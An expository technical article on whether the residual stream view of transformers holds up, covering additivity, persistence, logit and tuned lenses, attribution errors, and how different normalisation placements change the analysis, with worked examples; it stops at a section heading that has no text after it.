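# Does the residual stream view hold across transformer variants?

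## What the residual stream view claims

A transformer is a neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps one vector for each token, updates that vector step by step, and then uses it to predict the next token. This vector is called the *residual stream*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a network's weights and internal activity produce its output, usually describe the whole model in terms of this stream. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of everything added so far.

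*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the residual stream view its standard form. Much of the field's toolkit now depends on this view, but many current models depart from the design it describes. To judge how a departure affects the view, we first need to distinguish the parts that are true by arithmetic from the parts that are only tendencies of trained models. These tendencies are unreliable even in ordinary transformers.

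### The standard update

An embedding matrix turns each input token into a vector, a few hundred numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of blocks then modifies the vectors. Attention blocks move information between positions. Each head in a block computes weights over the tokens so far (the attention pattern) and collects a weighted mixture of vectors derived from those tokens' streams. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number (a neuron), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Finally, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

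Write xₗ for the stream at one position before block l, and Fₗ for whatever that block computes. The standard update is

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ)

(For an attention block Fₗ also depends on the streams at earlier positions, which the notation hides.) Substituting the equation into itself gives the *unrolled sum*:

xₙ = x₀ + F₀(x₀) + F₁(x₁) + … + Fₙ₋₁(xₙ₋₁)

Here x₀ is the embedding, and every term has a coefficient of exactly one, whether the weights are random or trained. The sum can be split further so that each attention head has its own term. Implementations usually join the heads' results and multiply them by one large output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix and adding the products gives the same vector.

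The equation leaves out normalisation, the rescaling that real models apply to the stream before a block uses it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in a footnote to their survey of the field, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, that they omit it, as interpretability studies often do. Elhage and colleagues also set it aside, but show in an appendix that everything in layer normalisation except the division by a token-dependent scale can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

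### Reads, writes and virtual weights

The 2021 paper works mostly with toy models that have at most two attention layers and no MLPs. A block *reads* by multiplying the stream by its input matrix, and *writes* by adding the product of its output matrix back to the stream. Because the stream does no processing of its own, any two blocks can be connected directly, however many others lie between them, by multiplying the earlier block's output matrix by the later block's input matrix. The product, which Elhage and colleagues call *virtual weights*, measures how strongly the later block picks up what the earlier one wrote.

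They apply the same idea to whole models under the name of path expansion. The smallest possible transformer embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits come from the matrix UE, where E is the embedding and U the unembedding. It can learn only which token tends to follow which. With one attention layer the model becomes a product of layers, and multiplying out the product gives a sum of paths:

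T = Id ⊗ UE + Σₕ Aₕ ⊗ (U Wₕ E)

Aₕ is the attention pattern of head h and acts across positions. Wₕ is the product of the head's value and output matrices and acts on the vector at each position. The first term is the direct path from embedding to logits, where the identity Id moves no information between positions. Each remaining term is a path through one head. A second layer adds paths through two heads in sequence.

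However, Aₕ depends nonlinearly on the input. As a thought experiment to get around this, we can run the model once, record the attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns fixed. The logits on the second run are then a linear function of the tokens. This general technique is called *frozen coefficients*. The analyst holds input-dependent scales or weights at the values they took on one input, so that the rest decomposes linearly. The decomposition is exact for that input but may not hold for others. Elhage and colleagues concede that the technique does not extend to MLPs, whose neurons are themselves nonlinear.

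They also argue that the stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so no single coordinate should mean anything in particular. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a 2023 study from the AI company Anthropic, examines evidence that some coordinates in trained models are special. It rules out layer normalisation and finite-precision arithmetic as causes, and provisionally attributes the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which normalises its updates separately for each coordinate.

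Virtual weights can also be exact without being informative, because a connection can be arithmetically correct and still play no useful part in what the model does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer trained without normalisation so that each path is a fixed product of matrices. In one example, the model completes the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the token "E" has to come after "IN". The logits split exactly into a direct path, an attention path and an MLP path. None of the three ranks "E" first; the top token is "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. "E" wins because all three score it fairly high. The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only do harm. It exists because thousands of tokens and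 features have to share a 256-dimensional stream. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats.

### Five properties

The phrase "residual stream" bundles together several claims that can fail separately.

*Additivity* is the claim that the stream is exactly a weighted sum of the embedding and the earlier writes. This is true by construction in the standard design, where all the weights equal one.

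*Persistence* means that a write reaches later blocks unchanged unless another block cancels it. The unrolled sum also guarantees this, but cancelling does seem to happen. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of it in MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, as they would if the neurons detected something in the stream and subtracted it. A write can also fade without being cancelled. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a post that examines GPT2-XL among other models, finds that the stream's norm grows with depth. Since blocks normalise what they read, an early write that no block has touched still makes up a shrinking share of what later blocks receive.

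*Single channel* is the claim that blocks communicate only through residual streams, with no other stored state and no side path. The most obvious possible counterexample is the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values that attention heads computed for past tokens so that later tokens can use them. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cache holds any information that the stream doesn't. They recomputed the keys and values from the stream entering each layer in six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The results matched the cache bit for bit wherever attention covered the full context. In a 30-layer model, they also replaced the streams from a question about the language spoken in France with those from the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" The model answered "Canberra" regardless of the layer at which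 they made the replacement, and its output distribution was identical to the one for the Australia prompt.

That last result was almost inevitable, since the same weights applied to the same vectors give the same output, but it is useful as a check that real implementations have no hidden path. The complete state is the whole set of streams, one for each position, because attention reads from all of them. Gemma 3-4B was an exception. In this model, 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. The values matched but the keys did not, which Qasim and colleagues trace to position information relative to the window. When they ran the model without its cache, accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give.

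*Common coordinates* means that a direction in the stream has roughly the same meaning at different depths, so the same readout can be used at all of them. None of the equations above implies this. A model could represent "plural" along one direction early on and along another later, if the blocks in between moved it. Addition makes it easy to keep a feature in the same direction, but we can't tell in advance whether a model will do so.

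*Fixed components* is the claim that the same list of blocks, each with its own weights, runs once on every input. Hardly anyone states this because it is plainly true of the standard design. But one can study "head 3 of layer 9" only if that head exists and runs on every input.

### What each tool needs

The main interpretability tools draw on these properties in different combinations.

| Tool | What the researcher does | What it relies on |
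| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | Applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at an intermediate depth | Common coordinates, persistence |
| Tuned lens | Does the same after an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) trained for that depth | A stable enough relation between that depth and the last one |
| Direct logit attribution | Multiplies a single write by the unembedding to get its share of a logit | Additivity, persistence, a frozen final scale |
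| Virtual weights | Multiplies one block's output matrix by a later block's input matrix | Additivity, persistence, fixed components |
| Activation patching | Replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output | Fixed components; single channel, if the patch is to carry the whole state |
| Steering | Adds a chosen vector to the stream while the model runs | Persistence; common coordinates, if one vector is to work at several depths |
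| Sparse autoencoder | Trains a model to rewrite an activation as a few active features out of a large dictionary | A fixed site with a consistent meaning |
| Crosscoder | Trains one shared set of features across several sites | Fixed sites that have features in common |

Activation patching requires the fewest assumptions. It does not require additivity, because the network runs forward from the altered point with its non-linearities intact. A sparse autoencoder does not require additivity either, as long as it is only used to describe activations at the point in the network where it was trained. Multiplying a feature's direction by the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes does rely on the view's assumptions.

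Steering depends on later blocks using the added vector. In support of this, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether adding it will change behaviour.

### A worked example

As an example, consider a model with three blocks, a stream with two coordinates and, for now, no normalisation. The embedding is (1, 0). The first block is an attention head that adds (0, 2) from an earlier token to the stream. The second is an MLP with one neuron, which subtracts 1 from the stream's second coordinate, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds the result times (1, −1) to the stream. The third does the same with the first coordinate, but uses (1, 1). The unembedding direction for the token of interest is (2, 1), so the token's logit is the second coordinate plus twice the first.

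| Term | Vector added | Stream afterwards | Logit lens reading | Direct attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| First write | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Second write | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Third write | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 8 | 3 |

The attributions 2, 2, 1 and 3 add up to the logit, 8. The logit lens scores the running total and direct logit attribution scores each increment, so without normalisation you can calculate either column from the other.

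Deleting the first write, (0, 2), lowers the logit from 8 to 2, a drop of 6, although the write's attribution is only 2. Without it, the second coordinate is 0 and the second block's neuron stays off. The first coordinate then stays at 1, so the third block's neuron stays off as well, and the final stream is just the embedding. The virtual weight between the first and third blocks is zero because the first write has no component along the coordinate that the third block reads. All of the first block's influence on the third therefore passes through the second.

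Activation patching would have revealed this. If we patch in the head's output from another input on which it writes (0, 1), the logit becomes 3. Removing the first unit of the write therefore lowers the logit by 5 and removing the second lowers it by only 1, although direct attribution assigns 1 to each. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that applies the same decomposition to models that output a single reward score, warns that a component's contribution to the sum and the effect of removing it "are different quantities".

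Adding back a final normalisation shows the effect of freezing its divisor. A common kind of normalisation divides the stream by its root mean square, which is about 2.55 for (3, 2), so the logit becomes 3.14. If the divisor is held at 2.55, the attributions are 0.78, 0.78, 0.39 and 1.18, which still sum to the logit, apart from rounding. But deleting the first write also changes the divisor, to 0.71, and the new logit is 2.83. The logit therefore falls by 0.31, less than half of the 0.78 attributed to that write. Without normalisation, the attribution was a third of the true effect.

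Descriptions of direct logit attribution often omit the step of freezing the normalisation scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the final logit a linear function of the summed layer outputs, but its own formula normalises the sum first, so the statement is correct only if the scale is frozen. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) states explicitly that the contributions are not separable. It takes a linear approximation around the final stream, then drops the correction factor because it acts almost like a plain rescaling in the three model families it studies (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3). Even with a frozen scale, the method divides up a logit rather than a probability, because the softmax comes afterwards. *IG-Lens* (2026) splits the probability exactly by adding up gradients along a path from each layer's stream to the next.

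### Additive, but linear in what?

John Hewitt's short note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* discusses the difference between the expected 2 and the actual 6. Researchers often say that the stream is linear and that this is why tools such as the logit lens and steering make sense. Hewitt asks what the stream is linear with respect to. If the writes are the columns of a matrix H, the stream is H multiplied by a vector of ones, which is a linear combination of the writes. But if a researcher adds a vector v at some layer, the stream at later layers is not simply H times ones plus v, or plus some simple function of v, because every column after the intervention changes. The MLPs and the normalisation respond non-linearly, and attention brings in information from other positions.

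Hewitt also objects to saying that blocks read linearly from the residual stream. An MLP's first step is a matrix multiplication, but that doesn't make the MLP as a whole any more linear. The MLP does ignore any direction outside the span of its input matrix, but no such direction exists if that matrix has full rank.

A stronger form of the objection is that the same description fits a plain network with no residual connections, where each layer's output replaces the previous layer's. The current state of that network is also H multiplied by a vector of coefficients, which are zero for every layer except the most recent. So if being a linear combination of layer outputs makes the transformer deeply linear, every neural network is deeply linear.

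The second argument proves somewhat less than the first. Both networks are linear combinations of their own layer outputs, but the coefficients differ, and the tools rely on those coefficients. When they are all one, a late block can still read an early write, and the unembedding can still score it. When they are zero, the early write survives only to the extent that each layer in between re-encodes it. Persistence sets the transformer apart, and "linear" was a poor word for it. This reply doesn't work against the first argument, because additivity accounts for the stream only on the run that produced it and doesn't predict what happens on a run in which somebody has changed something.

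Hewitt allows that additive interventions often work anyway, to some extent, perhaps because residual connections make it easy for training to find functions that use the stream additively. That would be an empirical fact about trained models rather than a theorem about the architecture, so the methods have to be judged by their results. Some have worked well. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, they removed the component of its stream along a direction associated with "Soccer" and added an equal amount along one for "Rugby". The model said "Rugby". Across fourteen such categories, the substituted item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

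### The logit lens on ordinary models

The logit lens has a more mixed record, and the clearest evidence comes from standard transformers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, start from the unrolled sum, in which the model adds all later writes to the stream at layer l, then normalises and unembeds the total to get its output. The logit lens sets those later writes to zero. This is harmless if they average to zero, but there is no reason why they should.

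The lens gives sensible-looking results on GPT-2, but on GPT-Neo-2.7B, a model of the same general type, it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues measured the lens's bias by averaging the probability it assigns to each vocabulary item over a large body of text and comparing this with the model's own average. The averages would match if the lens were unbiased, but for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B they diverged by around 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of two quite different models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differ by 0.0068 bits. The lens fails differently on BLOOM 560M. In more than half of that model's layers, the lens's top prediction is often the token the model has just read, which is not a plausible continuation.

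Their remedy, the tuned lens, corrects the stream before decoding it. It uses a learned constant vector to stand in for the average of the missing writes and a learned matrix to convert layer l's coordinates to those of the last layer. Training adjusts both to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final one, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The tuned lens had lower bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B and lower perplexity (it gave the actual next token a higher probability on average) across the models they tried, up to 20 billion parameters.

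The matrix's benefit is evidence about whether layers share coordinates. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 and dominate the stream's statistics from there on. With those removed, the remaining structure drifts smoothly, and distant layers resemble each other less than neighbouring ones do. A translator trained for one layer usually works on the next with a modest loss, which grows as the two layers' statistics become less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). So nearby layers share coordinates, but the coordinates drift over the full depth. The model works despite much of this drift. When the same group replaced the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time with a step that does nothing, only replacing the first layer did serious damage.

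They also checked whether the tuned lens relies on signals that the model itself does not use. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions whose erasure most changes the lens's output, then erased the same directions in the model. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

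Recent papers differ on how useful the tuned lens is. *What do your logits know?* (2026) uses it because its predictions at intermediate layers are better calibrated. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds it less useful than the plain logit lens for following a computation through the layers, because on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step it tends to "skip ahead" to the answer. The two papers can both be right, since a map trained to match the final output will learn whatever correlates with that output, even at depths where the model has not yet computed it. The second paper proposes the Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained matrix with the average first-order effect that a small change at layer l has on the last layer's residual stream, at the current position and later ones. The logit lens is the special case in which that matrix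 is the identity. In the last several layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian and logit lenses give nearly the same readings. They diverge in earlier layers, and in roughly the first third of the model even the Jacobian lens returns mostly noise.

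## Where normalisation is placed

Almost every transformer language model rescales its stream vectors somewhere, because training tends to become unstable otherwise. The unrolled sum leaves out this step. Designers can apply the rescaling to a block's input, to the stream after a block has written to it, or to the block's output. Each choice affects additivity and persistence differently.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

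LayerNorm takes a vector x with d coordinates, subtracts the mean μ of those coordinates and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, where σ = √((1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)²)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the bias, and divides by the root mean square instead:

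RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r, where r = √((1/d) Σᵢ xᵢ²)

The two divisors are equal when the coordinates average to zero. Both operations work on one token's vector at a time. Implementations add a small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.

Elhage and colleagues showed that an analyst can fold every part of normalisation into neighbouring weights except the division. The divisor, written s below for either kind of normalisation, depends on the vector being normalised. Doubling the vector doubles s, so the result is unchanged. A block after a normalisation therefore receives the direction of the stream but not its length.

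### Normalising what a block reads

Pre-LN models normalise a copy of the stream on its way into each block:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(Norm(xₗ))

No normalisation touches the xₗ that carries on to the next block, so the unrolled sum is still exact and every coefficient is still one. The reads do change. If W is a block's input matrix with the gain merged into it, the block receives

W xₗ/sₗ = (W x₀ + W F₀ + … + W Fₗ₋₁)/sₗ

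All the earlier writes share one divisor, so for any given token, virtual weights still give the right relative strengths for the connections into a block. Only the overall strength varies with the input. But the divisor, sₗ, depends on all the writes together, so a block that adds a long vector to the stream weakens every other signal that later blocks receive. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that this lets each component affect almost every later one, whether or not their weights connect them.

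The usual remedy is to freeze each s at its recorded value. This can go wrong when the analyst uses it to predict what would happen without some component. Let r be the final stream, c one write, u the unembedding direction of a token, s the divisor for r, and s′ the divisor for r − c. Subtracting c from the final stream and normalising again changes the logit by

r·u/s − (r − c)·u/s′ = c·u/s + (r − c)·u × (1/s − 1/s′)

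The term c·u/s is the frozen attribution. Freezing drops the other term, the rest of the unnormalised logit multiplied by the change in scale. The dropped term can be larger than the attribution if the write contributes little to this token and the other writes contribute a lot.

For the first write in the three-block example above, the frozen attribution is 0.784 and the dropped term is −0.475, so the true direct effect is 0.309. Freezing overstates this effect by a factor of 2.5, even though no other block's output has changed.

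### Two checks on the frozen scale

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a two-digit number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced this behaviour to a small set of attention heads and MLPs. As part of their evidence, they multiplied each component's output by the unembedding matrix without applying the final normalisation. By this measure, the MLPs in layers 9 and 10 promote exactly the years after the start year.

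To check whether the missing normalisation had distorted their results, Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with path patching, a form of activation patching that alters a component's effect along one route and leaves the other routes alone. They took the direct route from a component to the logits and replaced the component's contribution with its value on a sentence whose start year ended in 01. The model then normalised the altered stream as usual. For the most important neurons of MLP 10, the patterns across start and end years were essentially the same as before, and only the magnitudes differed. Patching the top ten neurons together gave the same result as adding up their separate effects. They conclude that worries about the original method "are not dire".

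The magnitudes were bound to differ somewhat, because without the division the numbers aren't in units of logits, and path patching measures a component against its output on the 01 sentence rather than against zero.

Baroni and colleagues measured the error in magnitude on 1,000 text sequences. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, they compared the frozen attribution for the correct next token with the true direct effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output and normalising again. The average error was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%.

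These results are compatible. A single neuron barely alters the length of the stream, and Hanna and colleagues examined the shape of an effect across many possible years on one task, while Baroni and colleagues examined its size for one token on ordinary text, where many heads contribute little and the dropped term can easily matter. Some of their 49% may also be harmless, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A frozen scale is good enough for finding which tokens a component favours, but the size of an attribution needs to be checked with an intervention.

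### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

A model without LayerNorm would need no frozen scale. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made one by replacing the divisor with a constant, the average over a sample of text. This is a more drastic step than freezing for attribution, which keeps the divisor that each token actually had. When he did it to every layer of GPT-2 small at once, the model broke beyond repair, with a loss that stayed far above 20 or became undefined. (Loss here is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token.)

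Removing the normalisations one at a time, with some fine-tuning after each removal, did work. The first token of a prompt and the end-of-text tokens initially needed their own constant, because their streams vary much more than those of other tokens. The finished model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, against 2.966 for a GPT-2 small that had the same fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million would produce about the same increase in loss as a gap of 0.05.

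Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training penalty that keeps the standard deviation of the stream similar across positions.

| Model | OpenWebText loss, fine-tuned with LayerNorm | OpenWebText loss without LayerNorm | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
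| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The largest model also had a mean loss of 130 on the Pile, against 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was close to the original's (1.09 against 1.01), so a very small number of sequences caused the high mean. The problem disappeared when the researchers left out sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

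In the small model without LayerNorm, the error of direct logit attribution fell from 49% to zero, because the attribution and the effect it estimates are then the same by definition. Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would find. Researchers had often blamed LayerNorm for this method's errors, but the errors probably come from the model's other non-linearities.

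A model that has been retrained to work without LayerNorm may still have used it beforehand, so the success of the removal is not enough to support Heimersheim's inference that linearising LayerNorm probably doesn't obscure important behaviour. GPT-2 Medium did use it. Its last MLP contains a few "confidence neurons" that have large output weights but shift all the logits by nearly the same amount, and a uniform shift cannot change the probabilities. These neurons can still make the model less confident by lengthening the residual stream vector, which raises the final divisor and brings the logits closer together. Replacing any of the top three with its average value raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. That model was also overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions down from 2.86 to 2.53. If an analyst freezes the scale, these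 neurons will appear to have almost no effect on the predictions.

### Growth of the stream with depth

In a pre-LN model, nothing limits the length of the stream. Suppose the embedding and every write have length 1 and are mutually orthogonal. After n writes, the stream has length √(n + 1), so each write's component is 1/√(n + 1) as long as the normalised vector that the next block receives. After 24 writes, this ratio is 1/5. The oldest write still contributes as much as the newest, but each one's relative contribution shrinks as more are added.

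In practice, writes to the residual stream vary in length. If the stream's norm grows exponentially, as measurements on GPT2-XL suggest, each block has to write in proportion to the existing norm, and the relative size of early writes shrinks faster than 1/√n. Growth also differs between tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the norm at the first position rises from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3 and ends up close to ten times that of other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stays between roughly 300 and 500.

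Designers have several ways to limit this growth. GPT-2 starts training with its blocks' output weights multiplied by 1/√(2L), where L is the number of layers and 2L the number of blocks. In the right-angle example, this would make the sum of all the writes as long as the embedding. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes a GPT-2 variant that trained unstably until its designers multiplied every write by 0.1. A fixed multiplier is easy to account for, since the coefficients in the unrolled sum become 0.1. Attention residuals are a more radical response to dilution, in which each block's input is a softmax-weighted mixture of earlier blocks' outputs.

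Researchers who train probes or sparse autoencoders on a pre-LN model have to choose between the raw stream and the normalised copy that the next block takes as input. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, compared the two for a structural probe, a linear map trained so that the distance between two words' vectors reflects the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. The map can absorb LayerNorm's mean subtraction and gain, and LayerNorm's bias cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. For this probe, raw and normalised vectors therefore differ only because LayerNorm divides each token's vector by a different number.

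On GPT-2, it made little difference whether the probe read the raw or the normalised stream. The best raw probe recovered 77.55% of the syntax tree's edges and the best normalised probe 77.41%, at neighbouring points in the network. The scores differed by more than 1.5 percentage points only at the deepest points, where the norm rises sharply. Vigneaux and colleagues trained one probe at each point, so they have no estimate of how much the scores vary between training runs, and the gap of 0.14 percentage points between the best probes may be noise. Syntax probes are also not very sensitive to this choice. A probe for the model's confidence, which GPT-2 controls partly through the stream's norm, might well depend on it.

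### Normalising the stream itself

The original transformer of 2017 used post-LN, which normalises the stream after each write:

xₗ₊₁ = Norm(xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ))

To unroll this, freeze every divisor and set aside the gain, the bias and the mean for the moment. Two steps are enough to show the pattern:

x₁ = (x₀ + F₀)/s₀

x₂ = (x₁ + F₁)/s₁ = x₀/(s₀s₁) + F₀/(s₀s₁) + F₁/s₁

After n blocks,

xₙ = x₀/(s₀s₁…sₙ₋₁) + Σₖ Fₖ/(sₖsₖ₊₁…sₙ₋₁)

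The stream is still a weighted sum of the embedding and the writes, but each write is now divided by the normalisation factors of its own block and every later one. The weights therefore depend on the input, so additivity holds only in a weaker form. Persistence is lost because later normalisations rescale a write even if no block cancels it.

In a post-LN model, restoring the gain and the mean subtraction adds a fixed matrix at each normalisation. Each normalisation between a write and a later block therefore stretches some of the write's coordinates and shrinks others. An analyst can still compute virtual weights by including those matrices in the product, but the weights are less informative than in a pre-LN model, where one unknown divisor scales all of a block's inputs together. An early write in a post-LN model has been divided more times than a late one, so their relative strength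 varies from token to token.

Normalising the stream after each write can greatly shrink earlier content. Suppose the normalised stream has length 1 and each write is just as long and perpendicular to it. Their sum has length √2, so normalisation divides by √2 and shrinks the old content to 1/√2 of its former size. After 24 blocks, the embedding has shrunk to (1/√2)²⁴, or 1/4096, of its original size.

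| Contribution to the stream after 24 blocks | Pre-LN | Post-LN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 1/5 | 1/4096 |
| First write | 1/5 | 1/4096 |
| 13th write | 1/5 | 1/64 |
| 23rd write | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 24th write | 1/5 | 1/√2 |

BERT-base, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words, uses post-LN and has 24 blocks. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) derives the model's unrolled sum in full and confirms that it matches the output vectors to within 10⁻⁷. The paper then measures how much of each vector comes from the input embedding, the attention blocks, the MLPs, and the accumulated biases and mean shifts. It projects each part onto the whole vector, so the four shares add up to one.

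The embedding dominates at first and falls to 0.045 at the last layer. The MLPs account for 0.4 or more in most layers, and attention accounts for less than 0.3 in all of them. Mickus and colleagues suggest that part of this difference arises because the MLP comes second in each layer, so its output passes through one fewer normalisation than attention's. Biases and mean shifts make up as much as 23% of the output.

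A share of 0.045 is small, but by the same measure the embedding in the example would end with far less, (1/4096)² or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If BERT's writes were at right angles to the stream, 0.045 would mean a loss of about 6% of length per block, compared with 29% in the example. So BERT's writes must be shorter than the stream or overlap with it, or the gains must make up for some of the loss. Post-LN weakens persistence by an amount that has to be measured in each model.

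The same factor appears in training. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) calculates that the gradient shrinks by about 1/√2 each time it passes back through a post-LN block, so the early blocks of a deep network receive almost no training signal. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general bound, that a normalisation can magnify a small change in its input by at most its largest gain divided by σ. The bound also applies to steering. If a researcher adds a small vector to the stream just before a normalisation with a large σ, little of that vector will remain in the output.

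### A logit lens for a post-LN chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose neural network is a post-LN transformer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies a version with 15 layers that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. This version uses DeepNorm, a variant of post-LN that multiplies the old stream by a constant (about 2.34 here) before adding each write. In the right-angle example, the embedding would keep about 8% of its length after the network's 30 blocks, compared with 1/32768 without the constant.

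The ordinary logit lens doesn't carry over to post-LN models. In a pre-LN model, applying the lens amounts to setting every later write to zero. But in a post-LN model, the later normalisations would still act on the stream even if the blocks wrote nothing, so a lens that skips them passes the output layers a vector in the wrong coordinates.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore went back to the definition and set all later writes to zero. They kept the later normalisations and their gains, and recomputed the means and standard deviations for the altered stream. They also removed the later biases because they considered a bias a kind of write. Keeping the biases changed the solve rate on chess puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Successive divisions collapse into one, so the method mainly adds the combined effect of the later gains to the ordinary lens.

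The lens lets each layer's output choose chess moves, so each layer can be tested as a player. In a tournament between these players, the one that used the input before any layer had an Elo rating of 351. The rating was 609 after one layer, 1,082 after eleven, 1,670 after fourteen and 2,268 for the full network. The full network failed some puzzles that an intermediate layer had solved. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", many of which require a sacrifice. In 63.4% of them, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention block, so in most cases the last MLP changed the answer.

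That MLP also writes a far longer vector than the earlier MLPs do. In a post-LN network, a long vector outweighs the existing content and also causes the normalisation that follows to shrink that content.

To test whether a preference for safe play was responsible, the researchers added a steering vector to the stream just before the last layer, reducing the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles and raised the share solved in a general set from 88.6% to 92.4%. Steering can therefore work on a post-LN stream, at least close to the output, where few normalisations remain.

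The evidence is weaker for the middle layers, where the ranking of moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking. The network may actually rank moves differently at that depth, or it may encode its ranking in a way that the later gains don't translate. A tuned lens could correct for a difference in encoding, but Sandmann and colleagues avoided it because its training penalises any disagreement with the final output, and they wanted to study that disagreement.

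### Normalising what a block writes

Some designs also normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream. *Peri-LN* (2025) writes the update as

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Norm(Fₗ(Norm(xₗ)))

Normalisation does not alter the stream itself, so additivity and persistence hold exactly as in a pre-LN model. The stream's growth is also easier to predict. Each write adds roughly the same amount to the stream's variance, so the variance rises linearly with depth, as in the right-angle example. Even if every write pointed in the same direction, the stream's length would grow at most linearly, because the gain limits the length of each write. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* reports that GPT-2 models with this design trained stably in every trial, whereas some pre-LN runs diverged.

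Normalising a block's output complicates the analysis inside the block. In a pre-LN model, an attention block writes the sum of its heads' outputs, and an MLP writes the sum of its neurons' outputs. With output normalisation, the block divides that sum by its root mean square before writing it, so the write is no longer linear in the block's last matrix. Suppose that one head produces (3, 0) and another produces (0, 4). Their sum is (3, 4), its root mean square is 3.54, and with a gain of one the block writes (0.85, 1.13). If a researcher deletes the second head, the root mean square falls to 2.12 and the block writes (1.41, 0). The first head's contribution grows by two thirds even though its output before normalisation is unchanged.

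Direct attribution to heads and neurons therefore needs an additional frozen scale for each block. Attribution to whole blocks does not, because the normalised write is the vector that enters the sum. Virtual weights must include the output gain, and each write adds a divisor that depends on the input, so they can no longer be used to rank connections from different blocks without reference to the input. Small outputs also become hard to interpret, because the normalisation stretches them to the usual length even when the block has nothing to contribute on that token.

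Google's Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each block. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises only the output, so each block reads the stream without rescaling it, and the block's input grows as the stream's norm grows.

### Which placements are in use

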